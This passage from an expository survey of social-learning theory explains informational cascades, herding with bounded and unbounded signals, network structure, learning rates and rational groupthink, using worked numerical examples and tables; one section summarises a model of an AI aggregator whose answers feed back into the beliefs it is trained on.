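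*p*(1 + *p*)/[*p*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)] = *p*(1 + *p*)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

| Accuracy of one signal | Accuracy of the herd | Majority of three independent informants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.648 |
| 0.70 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.972 |

Later people do better than Ann, as the imitation principle requires. But a thousand people who acted in turn are less useful to the observer than three who acted independently. If the thousand had revealed their signals, the observer would have been almost certain of the answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the herd achieves less than half of that improvement over a single signal, and almost none of it when signals are weak.

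Once a cascade has started, an observer without evidence of her own can do no better than copy the latest person, because combining all the choices gives the same answer. With *p* = 0.7, she would need a private signal that was right more than 75.3 percent of the time to justify going against the herd.

The outcome also depends on the order of the signals. If the first four are good, good, bad and bad, everyone may end up adopting the product, but if the two bad signals come first, everyone may reject it. An observer who saw the four signals directly would find them evenly balanced in either order.

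Herds are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. The odds in favour of the product stay at 3.05 to 1 however many people adopt it, so the thousandth adopter is no harder to persuade than the third. If a magazine publishes an unfavourable test that is as accurate as one private signal, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1, and the next person follows her own signal again.

Giving one person better evidence can make everyone else less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, Bob no longer has a reason to toss a coin. He copies Ann, and so does everyone after him, so the herd is right 71 percent of the time instead of 75.3. An equally accurate public announcement, made before anyone acts, would have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority,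 which reduced the senior judges' influence on the rest.

The herd is right more often, 84.5 percent of the time, if everyone who finds the evidence balanced follows their own signal instead of tossing a coin, because the first two choices then reveal both signals. People who do this are no less likely to be right themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bernardo and Welch in which overconfident people rely too much on their own signals, which helps those who come later in a similar way.

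### Should informants see one another's choices?

Someone trying to learn as much as possible from a group might try to stop its members from watching one another. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* tests this idea with three people who each decide whether to accept a product, using signals that are right 90 percent of the time. Anyone who finds the two states equally likely rejects the product. In a *star network*, the first two people decide independently and the third sees both choices. In a *complete network*, the second person also sees the first one's choice.

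In the star network, the first two choices reveal two signals. The third person has three independent signals including her own, so she follows the majority and is right 97.2 percent of the time.

In the complete network, the second person adopts only if both his own signal and the first person's are good. If the first person rejects, the second rejects too, so the third person can't tell what the second's signal was. She then rejects even if her own signal is good, because it only cancels the first person's bad one. She is right 93.6 percent of the time. The loss comes entirely from cases in which the three signals are bad, good and good, in that order. She rejects in these cases but should adopt, because they occur 8.1 percent of the time if the product is good and 0.9 percent if it is bad.

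One signal alone is right 90 percent of the time. Learning from the other two people raises the third person's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 3.6 if the second person has watched the first. The second person gains nothing from watching, since he is right 90 percent of the time either way.

The complete network can also do better than the star network. Suppose a good product produces a bad signal 10 percent of the time, an ordinary good signal 80 percent of the time and a conclusive good signal 10 percent of the time. A bad product produces a bad signal 40 percent of the time and an ordinary good signal 60 percent of the time. In the star network, the second person adopts after either kind of good signal, so the third can't tell which kind it was. In the complete network, if the second person has seen the first reject, he adopts only if his own signal is conclusive. A rejection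 followed by an adoption therefore proves that the product is good. The third person is right 77.05 percent of the time in the complete network, compared with 76.6 percent in the star network.

The paper calls the advantage of the star network the *responsiveness effect*, because people who act alone respond to their own signals. It calls the advantage of the complete network the *overturning effect*, because a person who goes against earlier choices reveals that her evidence is strong. Neither network is best in general. The paper proves that, with suitable priors and signals, any pattern of links among the earlier people can be best for the last person, provided that she sees everybody's choice.

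An organiser could also have the first few people act alone and then let everyone else see all the earlier choices. The paper looks for the best number of these "guinea pigs" when signals are sometimes conclusive and otherwise have a fixed accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is 70 percent. If more than about 32 percent of signals are conclusive, the last person does best when everyone sees all the earlier choices. If fewer than about 12 percent are conclusive and the group has an odd number of people, she does best when all the others act alone. Between those two levels, the best number of guinea pigs depends on the size of the group.

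### Signals strong enough to break a herd

Whether a wrong herd can last forever depends on how strong the strongest private signals are. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that people who see all earlier choices are certain to choose correctly from some point on if private signals are unbounded, but may herd on the wrong choice if signals are bounded.

Bikhchandani and colleagues outline the proof. Let *R* be the log-odds that an outsider would assign to the good state after seeing the choices so far, and let *r* be the log-likelihood ratio of the next person's private signal. The next person adopts if *R* + *r* is positive. The outsider's probability of the good state always equals its expected value after the next choice, and a bounded sequence with this property converges.

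If signals are bounded, *r* always lies between −*M* and *M* for some number *M*. Once *R* is above *M* or below −*M*, no signal can change the next person's choice, so *R* stops moving. *R* therefore stays bounded, and the outsider never becomes certain.

Now suppose signals are unbounded but *R* still settles at some finite value. Some signals would be strong enough to outweigh that value, so each later person would adopt with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and that probability would be higher if the product was good. The outsider would then see an endless series of about equally informative choices and, by the law of large numbers, become certain, which contradicts the assumption that *R* stays finite. *R* must therefore grow without limit in one direction. It can't be the wrong direction, because events to which a Bayesian gives a probability of 99 percent happen 99 percent of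 the time, and events a Bayesian is certain of always happen.

The two example signals from the first section show both cases. With the bounded signal, private beliefs lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so no signal can outweigh odds of more than 3 to 1. If the first person adopts, the outsider's odds rise to 1.67 to 1. Further adoptions raise them to 2.14, 2.46 and 2.66, and they approach 3 without reaching it. Each choice still depends on the private signal, but less and less. Smith and Sørensen call this a *limit cascade*. The herd is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for one person alone.

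With the unbounded signal, the private belief is *s*, with density 2*s* if the product is good and 2 − 2*s* if it is bad. If the odds are currently *x* to 1, the next person adopts when *s* is above 1/(1 + *x*). An adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1 + 2/*x*, so it adds 2 to the odds. After ten adoptions, the odds are 21 to 1. But a rejection changes the odds from *x* to *x*/(2*x* + 1), which is always below 1/2. If the eleventh person rejects the product, the outsider should think it only 33 percent likely to be good. The drop is this large because the first ten choices partly repeated one another, and the eleventh person must have had strong evidence to go against them.

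This example also shows why only wrong herds have to break. After *n* adoptions of a bad product, the next person rejects it with probability about 1/(*n* + 1). These probabilities add up to infinity, so somebody is certain to break the run eventually. If the product is good, the probability of rejection is only 1/(4(*n* + 1)²), which has a finite sum over all *n*. The probability that everyone adopts a good product, from the first person on, is 2/π, or about 64 percent. The theorem sets no limit on how long a wrong run can last.

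### Other ways of watching

Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Social Learning Equilibria*, ignore the order of events and study only where a very large group ends up. Its members may have acted in groups, talked to their neighbours or changed their minds several times, rather than each acting once in turn. If everyone ends up knowing everyone else's choice and is content with their own, they all make the same choice. That choice is right if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded, so that private beliefs lie between β and 1 − β, it is right with probability at least 1 − β. The herd is therefore at least as reliable as a person who received the strongest possible signal. The herd in the bounded example above is right 75 percent of the time, which is exactly this minimum.

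Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012), in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, prove that with bounded signals, no rules a designer gives people for how to act can ensure that everyone is right from some point on. If some rules did, a particular sequence of choices ending in unbroken adoption would have positive probability when the product was good. With bounded signals, the chance of departing from that sequence at any step can differ between the two states only by a limited factor. The same sequence would therefore also have positive probability when the product was bad, so a wrong herd could still form.

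If each person sees at least the last two choices, a designer can set rules that make the probability of a right choice tend to one, although occasional mistakes never stop. No rules can achieve this if each person sees only the last choice. The rules that work are elaborate, and people would not adopt them voluntarily. Drakopoulos and colleagues show that people who care only about their own accuracy don't learn the state, and neither do people who also care about the accuracy of everyone after them.

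People who act repeatedly may have reasons to hide or reveal what they know. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2026) models people who each have one signal, choose repeatedly, and care about the future. If there are enough people and they are patient enough, the same situation can lead to almost perfect learning or to almost no learning from others. In the good case, a few people act on their signals against their immediate interest, because this may lead the rest to reveal what they know. In the bad case, people ignore their own signals because acting on them would make others wait longer before acting on theirs. An observer who knew everyone's evidence and aims would still need to know which pattern they were following.

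An observer may also see some choices more often than others. Online shops, for example, may display purchases but not decisions against buying. Suppose a shop displays half of all purchases and a tenth of all refusals, and the observer sees 150 purchases and 70 refusals. In this sample, 68 percent of people bought the product. Dividing each count by its display probability gives 300 purchases and 700 refusals, so only 30 percent actually bought it. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves that people who know the display probabilities can make such corrections and still learn the state if their private signals are strong enough. If they know whose choices are missing, they can also learn from the gaps. But an arbitrarily small error about the display probabilities can prevent learning, because people may treat a missing record as proof of a particular choice.

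### Why belief reports help

If the informants report exact probabilities instead of choosing between two actions, everyone can keep learning. When each informant hears all the earlier reports, the log-odds she reports are the previous informant's log-odds plus her own log-likelihood ratio, so anyone can recover her private signal by subtraction. Even bounded signals therefore lead to the truth in the end. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* that people also learn the state if their actions reveal their exact beliefs, as they do under the squared penalty described earlier.

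The observer still has to combine these reports differently from independent ones. If the first of two informants reports 70 percent, and the second has an equally strong signal and has heard that report, the second will report 84.5 percent, which is already the right answer. Adding the log-odds of the two reports would count the first informant's evidence twice and give 92.7 percent. When each informant has heard all the earlier reports, the observer needs only the last report.

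Cascades can return when people have to round their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider evenly spaced choices from 0 to 1, with a penalty for squared error. If signals are right 70 percent of the time and the choices are 0, 1/2 and 1, the first person always chooses 1/2, because both of her possible beliefs, 0.3 and 0.7, are closer to 1/2 than to 0 or 1. Her choice reveals nothing, and everyone after her does the same. The typical error is 0.5, but it falls below 0.2 with five choices. If signals are right only 51 percent of the time, the first person always chooses 1/2 even when there are 49 choices, about two percentage points apart.

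Even with an unlimited range of choices, people can all copy the same mistake if the payoffs give them no reason to adjust slightly. In Banerjee's model, people try to guess a number between 0 and 1, and only an exact match earns anything. A person who sees someone else's guess might have reason to copy it, since it could be exactly right, but she has no reason to move it a little towards her own signal, so everyone may end up with the same wrong number.

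### More than two states

Smith and Sørensen's condition becomes very hard to satisfy when there are three or more states. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3, and each person's signal is the state plus normal noise. A very high signal is strong evidence for state 3 and a very low one is strong evidence for state 1, but no value of the signal is strong evidence for state 2 against both of the others.

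Kartik and colleagues simulate such a case. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, and the three states start with probabilities of 35, 10 and 55 percent. Each state has one best action. We can calculate that no single signal raises the probability of state 2 above about 14 percent, which is too low for anyone to choose action 2. The first person is therefore certain to be wrong if the state is 2.

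People still learn the state eventually. If somebody chooses action 1, a later person with a high enough signal will be convinced that action 1 is wrong, even if she then chooses action 3. A low enough signal will later rule out action 3 in the same way. As people switch back and forth, those who follow them become more confident that the state is in the middle. At some point a person can choose action 2, and eventually everyone does.

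Kartik and colleagues call the condition behind this result *excludability*. It requires that, for any two actions, anyone who thinks the first might be better than the second could receive a private signal that makes them almost certain it is. Nobody needs to be able to identify the best action alone. Excludability guarantees learning even if people see only some of the earlier choices, provided that later people do not keep looking only at the same early group. When there are two states and the best action depends on the state, excludability is equivalent to having unbounded signals. When there are finitely many states and excludability fails, people will fail to learn for some set of available actions.

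The condition depends on the decision as well as on the signals. Normal noise satisfies it whenever the preference between any two actions changes at most once as the state rises, as it does in the simulation. Suppose instead that people with the same kind of signal only have to say whether the state is 2. They start out giving state 2 a probability of 10 percent, and no signal can raise that above 14 percent, so the first person says no whatever she sees. Everyone after her also says no, even if the state is 2.

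### When the signals may be worthless

So far everyone has known that the private signals contain useful evidence. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) allows for some chance that the source of everyone's signals is pure noise, and an observer tries to find out from people's choices whether it is. With even prior odds, people always act as if their signals were informative, because they have nothing to lose by doing so if the signals are noise.

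An informative source with unbounded signals eventually leads everyone to the right choice, so the observer can recognise noise only if the noise keeps people from settling on one choice. Huang proves that whether it does depends on how often the noise produces signals that look extreme. If it produces them about as often as an informative source does, or more often, someone eventually breaks every run of identical choices, and the observer learns that the source is noise. If it produces them much less often, people may agree forever.

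With the unbounded signal *s* from the earlier example, if the noise spreads *s* evenly between 0 and 1, the next person breaks a run of *n* identical choices with probability 1/(2*n* + 2). These probabilities add up to infinity, so no run lasts forever. If the noise instead concentrates *s* around 1/2, with density 6*s*(1 − *s*), a run that starts with the first person can last forever. A run of any given length from the start is then exactly as likely as with informative signals, so an observer who sees the first million people all adopt the product learns nothing about whether any of them had useful evidence. If she first thought that the source was equally likely to be informative or noise, her probability that the product is good approaches but never exceeds 75 percent, even if the source is informative and the herd is right.

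When signals are normally distributed and the noise is centred between the averages of the informative signals for the two states, the observer learns whether the source is informative only if the noise has a larger variance than the informative signals. Huang simulated a source that was really noise, with 1,000 runs for each of two noise variances and a variance of 2 for informative signals. When the noise had a variance of 3, the observer's average belief that the source was informative had fallen to about 30 percent by the 60th person. When it had a variance of 1, the average belief levelled off at about 48 percent after 20 people.

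These results hold only if the product's two possible states are equally likely at the start. If one state is more likely, people who become convinced that their signals are noise will choose the action that suits that state. Their choices then give the observer no further information about the source, and Huang shows that the observer is never guaranteed to learn whether the source is informative.

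### Better evidence can leave later people worse off

A person who decides alone is never worse off with a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, show that people who learn from one another's choices can be worse off, even if everyone's signal improves.

Suppose that doctors decide in turn whether to prescribe a new drug, which is equally likely to work or not. Prescribing it is worth 1 if it works and −3 if it doesn't, so a doctor needs to be more than 75 percent sure. Each doctor runs a small trial and sees what the earlier doctors decided. If the drug doesn't work, the trial proves this 90 percent of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. If the drug works, a good trial proves it 80 percent of the time. A poor trial proves it only 60 percent of the time, so it is a garbling of the good one.

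If a good trial is inconclusive, the first doctor is only 67 percent sure that the drug works and doesn't prescribe it. The second doctor then can't tell whether the trial was inconclusive or proved that the drug fails. If a poor trial is inconclusive, the first doctor is 80 percent sure that the drug works and prescribes it, so a first doctor who doesn't prescribe it must have had proof that it fails.

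| | Expected payoff with good trials | Expected payoff with poor trials |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Second doctor | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| Third doctor | 0.496 | 0.4985 |

The first doctor does better with the good trial, but every later doctor does slightly better with the poor one. If the doctors could see one another's results instead of only their decisions, no doctor would do worse with the good trial.

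Sato and Shimizu ask when one kind of signal is at least as good as another for every person in the sequence, whatever the decision. Unless the other signal is worthless, the better one must be unbounded, because with a bounded signal people stop learning from one another in some decisions. A signal that proves the true state often enough is better for everyone. For example, one that proves it at least 40 percent of the time in each state is better for everyone than a symmetric signal that is right 70 percent of the time. With two-valued signals and two actions, the more informative signal is almost always at least as good for everyone, as intuition suggests, because without ties each choice reveals either the whole signal or nothing.

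### An aggregator that learns from its own users

Informants may also learn from a summary of everyone's beliefs, and what they learn then affects the next summary. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that is trained on people's beliefs and whose answers influence those beliefs. The people in the model repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs around them (DeGroot learning) rather than using Bayes' rule.

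Without the AI system, everyone ends up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of the original private signals. If the signals are equally good, equal weights would be best, but more influential people get more weight. For instance, if three people have influences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their final belief is only as accurate as the average of about 2.7 independent signals.

The system could correct this by giving more weight to the people whom others overlook. But its designer may not know exactly who listens to whom or how much people rely on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if the system updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves learning in every situation the designer considers plausible. If it updates too quickly, no such range exists. The system then keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced and reinforces any imbalance already in them.

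Separate systems for particular communities or topics avoid much of this problem, because an error in one does not automatically spread to the others. In the model, these local systems improve learning in every situation considered, even if they update quickly. Replacing them with a single global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

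## Eventual correctness and accuracy at a given time

Most of the informants discussed so far had a single private signal. Many real informants keep receiving new ones, like a shopkeeper who learns about demand from each day's customers. With enough signals, even a weak informant may learn the truth alone. An observer who listens to several informants can still gain, either because together they can work out something none of them could ever learn alone, or because she learns the truth sooner.

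### What no informant could learn alone

*Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) gives an example with four possible states and two informants. In every period, each informant sees a signal of 0 or 1. The table shows how often the signal is 0.

| State | Informant 1 | Informant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Informant 1 can never tell state 1 from state 2, because her signals have the same distribution in both. Informant 2 can never tell state 1 from state 3 for the same reason. If the four states are equally likely at the start, each informant alone will eventually be right 75 percent of the time, since each recognises two of the states and has to guess between the other two.

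An observer who hears both informants can always identify the state eventually. In state 1, informant 1 becomes almost certain that the state is 1 or 2, and informant 2 becomes almost certain that it is 1 or 3. Only state 1 fits both. The observer can work this out from their guesses alone. If informant 1 guesses state 2 and informant 2 guesses state 3, the observer can conclude that the state is 1, although neither named it.

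The informants may take a long time to become that certain. An informant who only has to tell a frequency of 1/2 from one of 3/5 is still wrong about 16 percent of the time after 100 signals. After 1,000 signals, the error rate falls to less than one in a thousand.

The observer can also end up knowing much more than what is common knowledge between the informants. Cripps shows that if the informants never communicate, the only thing that becomes approximately common knowledge between them is whether the state is 4. In state 1, for example, informant 1 thinks the state might be 2, in which case informant 2 would know it was 2.

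For a group to identify the true state from its members' separate evidence, at least one member must be able to tell it apart from each false state. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, prove that this is enough even if people combine their beliefs crudely. In their model, each person updates her belief on her own new signal by Bayes' rule and then averages the result with her neighbours' latest beliefs:

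new belief = *a* × (own belief after the new signal) + Σ *a*ⱼ × (neighbour *j*'s last belief),

where the weights add up to one. Everyone eventually becomes certain of the true state if information can flow from each person to every other, everyone gives some weight to her own signals, and at least one person did not rule out the truth at the start.

Earlier work needed a stronger assumption, that each person sometimes sees a signal that is more likely in the true state than in any state she can tell apart from it. Molavi and Jadbabaie show how restrictive this is with a coin that lands heads 1/3 of the time, when the alternatives are 1/4 and 3/5. Heads is most likely under 3/5 and tails is most likely under 1/4, so no single toss is most likely under the true frequency. But the sequence heads, tails, tails is, with a probability of 0.148 under 1/3, compared with 0.141 under 1/4 and 0.096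 under 3/5.

More signals do not help if the state affects only how the informants' signals relate to each other. Suppose the two nurses from the blood-type example each saw one sample from a new pair every day, and the pairs matched either every day or never. Each nurse's own samples would look the same in both cases, so both nurses would report a probability of 1/2 forever.

### The learning rate

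Now suppose there are two states and each informant would eventually learn the true one alone. An observer who combines their reports can then gain only speed. Economists usually measure speed with the learning rate,

*r* = limit of −(1/*t*) ln Pr(mistake in period *t*), as *t* grows.

The probability of a mistake then shrinks like e^(−*rt*), apart from factors that change more slowly than an exponential.

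To find the rate for one isolated person, let *L* be the log-likelihood ratio of one of her signals, counted as positive when it favours the true state. She chooses wrongly when her total after *t* signals is negative (with an even prior). For any *z* ≥ 0, e^(−*z* × total) is at least 1 in those cases, so the probability of a mistake is at most its expected value. The signals are independent over time, so that expected value is a product of *t* equal factors, and

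Pr(mistake) ≤ (E[e^(−*zL*)])ᵗ.

A classical theorem about random walks states that the best choice of *z* gives the true exponent, so the isolated rate is

*r*₁ = max over *z* ≥ 0 of −ln E[e^(−*zL*)].

For a symmetric two-valued signal of accuracy *p*, the best *z* is 1/2 and the rate is −(1/2) ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). When *p* = 0.75, the rate is 0.144, so in the long run each further signal cuts the probability of a mistake by about 13 percent.

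The learning rate describes how fast the probability of being wrong shrinks, not how large it is. After 11 signals, e^(−0.144 × 11) is about 0.21, but the person is wrong only 3.4 percent of the time. Two groups with the same learning rate can therefore have very different accuracy in any given period.

If *n* people share all their signals, and the signals are conditionally independent, then after *t* periods everyone has *nt* signals instead of *t*. Their learning rate is *n* times that of an isolated person.

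An observer who sees only choices can also learn much faster from a larger group, as long as its members don't watch one another. Suppose she follows the majority of the latest choices of 101 isolated people. She is wrong only if at least 51 of them are wrong at once, and their errors are independent, so her learning rate is 51 times that of one person.

### Rational groupthink

The rate of learning stops growing with group size if members see one another's choices. In the model in *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014), each person receives a new signal in every period, makes the best choice for that period and then sees what everyone else chose. If the signals are normally distributed, a group of any size eventually makes more mistakes than four people who share their signals.

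Harel and colleagues prove this by calculating how likely it is that everyone chooses wrongly in every period. Suppose the state is good and everyone has chosen "bad" so far. How much evidence of her own does a person need before she breaks ranks? Write the answer as *qt*, a total log-likelihood ratio that grows with the number of periods, and let *m* be the average log-likelihood ratio of one signal in favour of the true state. With normal signals, the probability that one person's evidence has stayed below *qt* in the good state is roughly

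e^(−*t*(*m* − *q*)²/(4*m*)).

In the bad state, the probability that it has stayed below *qt* never falls to zero. Each of the other *n* − 1 people's conformity therefore counts as evidence of about *t*(*m* − *q*)²/(4*m*) for the bad state. The person breaks ranks when her own evidence outweighs all of this, so

*q* = (*n* − 1)(*m* − *q*)²/(4*m*), which gives *q* = *m*(√*n* − 1)/(√*n* + 1).

If people needed more evidence than this to break ranks, their conformity would mean little, so a doubter would need less evidence to go against them. The reverse would be true if people needed less evidence than this.

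The people's evidence is independent given the state, so the probability that all *n* of them stay in line is the expression above raised to the power *n*. For normal signals, *m* is four times the isolated rate, so the probability that everyone is always wrong shrinks at

4*n*/(√*n* + 1)²

times the isolated rate. A person's probability of a mistake can't shrink any faster than that.

| People in the group | Learning rate with shared signals | Upper limit if they see only choices |
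|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.92 |

(The rates are multiples of an isolated person's.)

Harel and colleagues prove that if everyone in a group has been wrong in every period for long enough, each person's own signals almost certainly strongly favour the right choice. In a group of four, the threshold *q* is a third of *m*, so a person can go along with the others even while their own evidence for the truth grows at nearly a third of the normal rate. Harel and colleagues call this *rational groupthink* because it can happen without any desire to conform.

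An outside observer who sees all the choices faces the same limit. She knows less than a member does one period later, because that member has seen the same choices and has private signals too. But she can always copy a member, so she learns at the same rate as the members. Combining everyone's choices therefore does not produce a faster learning rate than following any one member.

### The first few periods

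A group with a low learning rate can still be highly accurate. If 10,000 people each have a signal that is right 84 percent of the time, the majority of their first choices is almost certain to be right, and everyone can follow it from the second period on. The limit on the rate only means that the tiny remaining probability of a mistake shrinks slowly. For a given signal quality, the probability of a right choice in any period after the first approaches one as the group grows.

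Harel and colleagues therefore also study groups in which the total amount of evidence stays the same however many people share it. In each period, the *n* people together receive as much evidence as one normal signal with a standard deviation of 1, so each person's own signal has a standard deviation of √*n*. As the group grows, the probability that everyone repeats the first period's majority choice approaches one over any fixed number of periods, because it becomes very unlikely that even one person has signals strong enough to outweigh that majority.

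The group's accuracy then stays at that of the first vote. It can't exceed 84 percent, the accuracy people would reach if they shared their first-period signals, and it is about 79 percent because they see only one another's choices. The table compares very large groups whose members watch one another with groups whose members don't, for an observer who follows the majority of the latest choices.

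| Period | Members watch one another | Isolated members | Shared signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| 9 | 78.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

By the ninth period, an observer of a group whose members watch one another is wrong about 25 times as often as an observer of isolated members, even though both observers see only choices and the members of both groups have equally good signals. But isolation makes the members themselves less accurate, and each does hardly better than a coin toss.

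### Limits for other networks and other behaviour

People who care about the future might make a choice that looks wrong today to get others to reveal more tomorrow. People also rarely see everyone else's choices. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) allows for both. It assumes that people see only their neighbours' choices, that a chain of observation connects everyone to everyone else, and that signals are bounded.

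The learning rate is still limited. If each signal is right 90 percent of the time, a group of 1,000 people learns no faster than ten people who share their signals, whatever the shape of the network and however patient the people are. The group therefore loses at least 99 percent of its information.

The argument is by contradiction. Everyone must learn at the same rate, because each person can copy a neighbour. Suppose that this rate were higher than a person's own signals could support. What people learned from their neighbours would then become so precise that their own signals could no longer change their choices. Those choices would stop carrying new information, and nobody could keep learning that fast.

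Huang and colleagues also calculated how often people are right in the first ten periods if they stand in a line and see only the people next to them. In each of those periods, the people in the line were right less often than a group of five who shared their signals, however long the line was.

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, shows that the loss would remain even if people were willing to inform others at their own expense. If a planner could tell everyone exactly how to behave, the slowest learner's rate still could not exceed a fixed limit. With two states and equally good informants, the limit is the average log-likelihood ratio of one signal in favour of the true state, in whichever state that average is smaller. For two-valued signals, this is (2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

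| Accuracy of one signal | Isolated rate | Huang and colleagues' limit | Brandl's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 39.7 times | 3.97 times |
| 75% | 0.144 | 15.3 times | 3.82 times |
| 90% | 0.511 | 8.6 times | 3.44 times |

A planner can't avoid the limit either. If everyone learned much faster than it allows, people in the bad state would almost never depart from "bad" once they had settled on it. The signals that would make someone depart are more probable in the good state, but only by a limited factor, because each signal has limited strength. So if departures became rare fast enough in the bad state, they would also be rare in the good state. Everyone would then have a positive probability of choosing "bad" forever in the good state, which contradicts the assumption that they learn.

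A planner can get close to the limit in a large group. If everyone sees everyone else, the planner can have each person follow her own signals when they are about as decisive as she would expect by that time, and otherwise make the previous period's most popular choice. Most people then act on their own evidence most of the time, so the popular choice is very reliable. Selfish people would not follow this rule, because each could do better by always making the popular choice.

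Brandl's limit applies to the slowest learner, so others can learn faster if that person learns more slowly. Suppose that half the members of a group of *n* people always choose according to their latest signal alone. Their accuracy never improves, but their choices reveal every signal they receive, and anyone who watches them learns *n*/2 times as fast as an isolated person. An observer who can instruct her informants could use this arrangement.

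The limit also depends on each state having only one best choice. If two brands of the right drug were equally good, doctors could prescribe the right drug and use the choice of brand to show their latest signal. Everyone would then learn as fast as if they shared their signals.

| | Who sees whom | How people behave | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel and colleagues | Everyone sees everyone | Each makes the best choice for the current period | Independent, bounded or unbounded |
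| Huang and colleagues | A chain links everyone to everyone | Rational, with any degree of patience | Independent and bounded |
| Brandl | Any network | Any behaviour | Bounded, may be correlated between people |

People who exchange beliefs instead of choices can also learn slowly if they combine those beliefs badly. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) extend the kind of model that Molavi and Jadbabaie studied to people who each combine beliefs in their own way and may change how they do so over time. Under certain conditions, everyone still learns the state, at a rate with an upper limit that depends only on how informative their signals are. But with some ways of combining beliefs, a single person with uninformative signals can slow the whole group's learning to below any exponential rate.

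### When each person acts only once

In the herding models of the previous section, each person has one signal and acts once, after seeing all the earlier choices. If signals are unbounded, everyone after some point chooses correctly. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, ask how quickly an observer of these choices becomes confident.

If she saw the signals themselves, her log-odds for the true state would grow in proportion to the number of people. With choices, they always grow more slowly than that, so her learning rate is zero. How much more slowly depends on the signals. For some distributions, the growth is almost proportional. For normal signals with means of +1 and −1 and standard deviation σ, the log-odds after *t* people grow like

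(2√2/σ) × √(ln *t*).

With σ = 1, this formula gives log-odds of about 10.5 after a million choices. Five or six signals would give the observer about the same log-odds on average.

The observer's log-odds grow slowly because a choice that everybody expects carries little information. Once she is confident, each further person who follows the herd raises her log-odds by roughly the probability that this person would have chosen differently if the other state were true. That probability shrinks as everyone becomes more confident.

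Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also show that people rarely switch back and forth many times, whatever the signals. If it takes a long time for everyone to be right, that is usually because of a single long run of wrong choices.

### Finitely many mistakes, but infinitely many on average

With unbounded signals, the number of people who ever choose wrongly is always finite, but its average may be infinite. Economists call learning *efficient* if the average is finite. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* that Peter Sørensen gave an example with an infinite average in 1996 and conjectured that the average was infinite for all signals, which turned out to be false.

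Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the exact condition. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a private belief is at most *x*, when the two states are equally likely. For signals that treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when

∫ d*x*/*F*(*x*), taken from 0 to 1, is finite.

The integral can be infinite only because *F*(*x*) is small near zero. If beliefs near zero are too rare, wrong runs last too long. Rosenberg and Vieille also show that efficiency does not depend on whether people see all the earlier choices or only the latest one.

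If *F*(*x*) behaves like *x*^α near zero, the integral is finite when α < 1 and infinite when α ≥ 1. A larger α means very strong signals are rarer. The unbounded signal from the first section has densities 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*. Averaged over the two states, its private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *F*(*x*) = *x* and α = 1, the smallest value for which the integral is infinite.

For this signal we can calculate the average directly. We know from the previous section that *n* adoptions in a row raise the odds from even to 2*n* + 1, and that a run of adoptions of a good product lasts forever with probability 2/π. The odds are also the probability of *n* straight adoptions of a good product divided by the probability of *n* straight adoptions of a bad one. For large *n*, the probability that the first *n* people all adopt a bad product is therefore about

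(2/π)/(2*n* + 1), or roughly 1/(π*n*).

The probability that the first thousand people all make this mistake is only about 1 in 3,000. But the average length of this opening run of mistakes is the sum, over all *n*, of the probability that the first *n* people all make it, and that sum is infinite. Each time the number of people grows tenfold, the opening run alone adds 0.73 to the average number of mistakes.

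A similar calculation explains the threshold for other signals. The odds after *n* adoptions grow like *n*^(1/α), so the probability of a wrong opening run of length *n* shrinks like *n*^(−1/α). With α = 1/2 this is 1/*n*², which has a finite sum over *n*, but with α = 2 it is 1/√*n*, and the sum is infinite. Learning from normal signals is also inefficient, and worse than in any of these cases, because strong normal signals are rarer than any power of *x*.

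An infinite average matters most to someone adding up the harm over a very long future. An observer who has to decide after a hundred people will care more about the chance of being wrong at that point. If private beliefs are evenly spread, the chance that the first hundred people have all adopted a bad product is only 0.3 percent.

### Hiding information and paying dissenters

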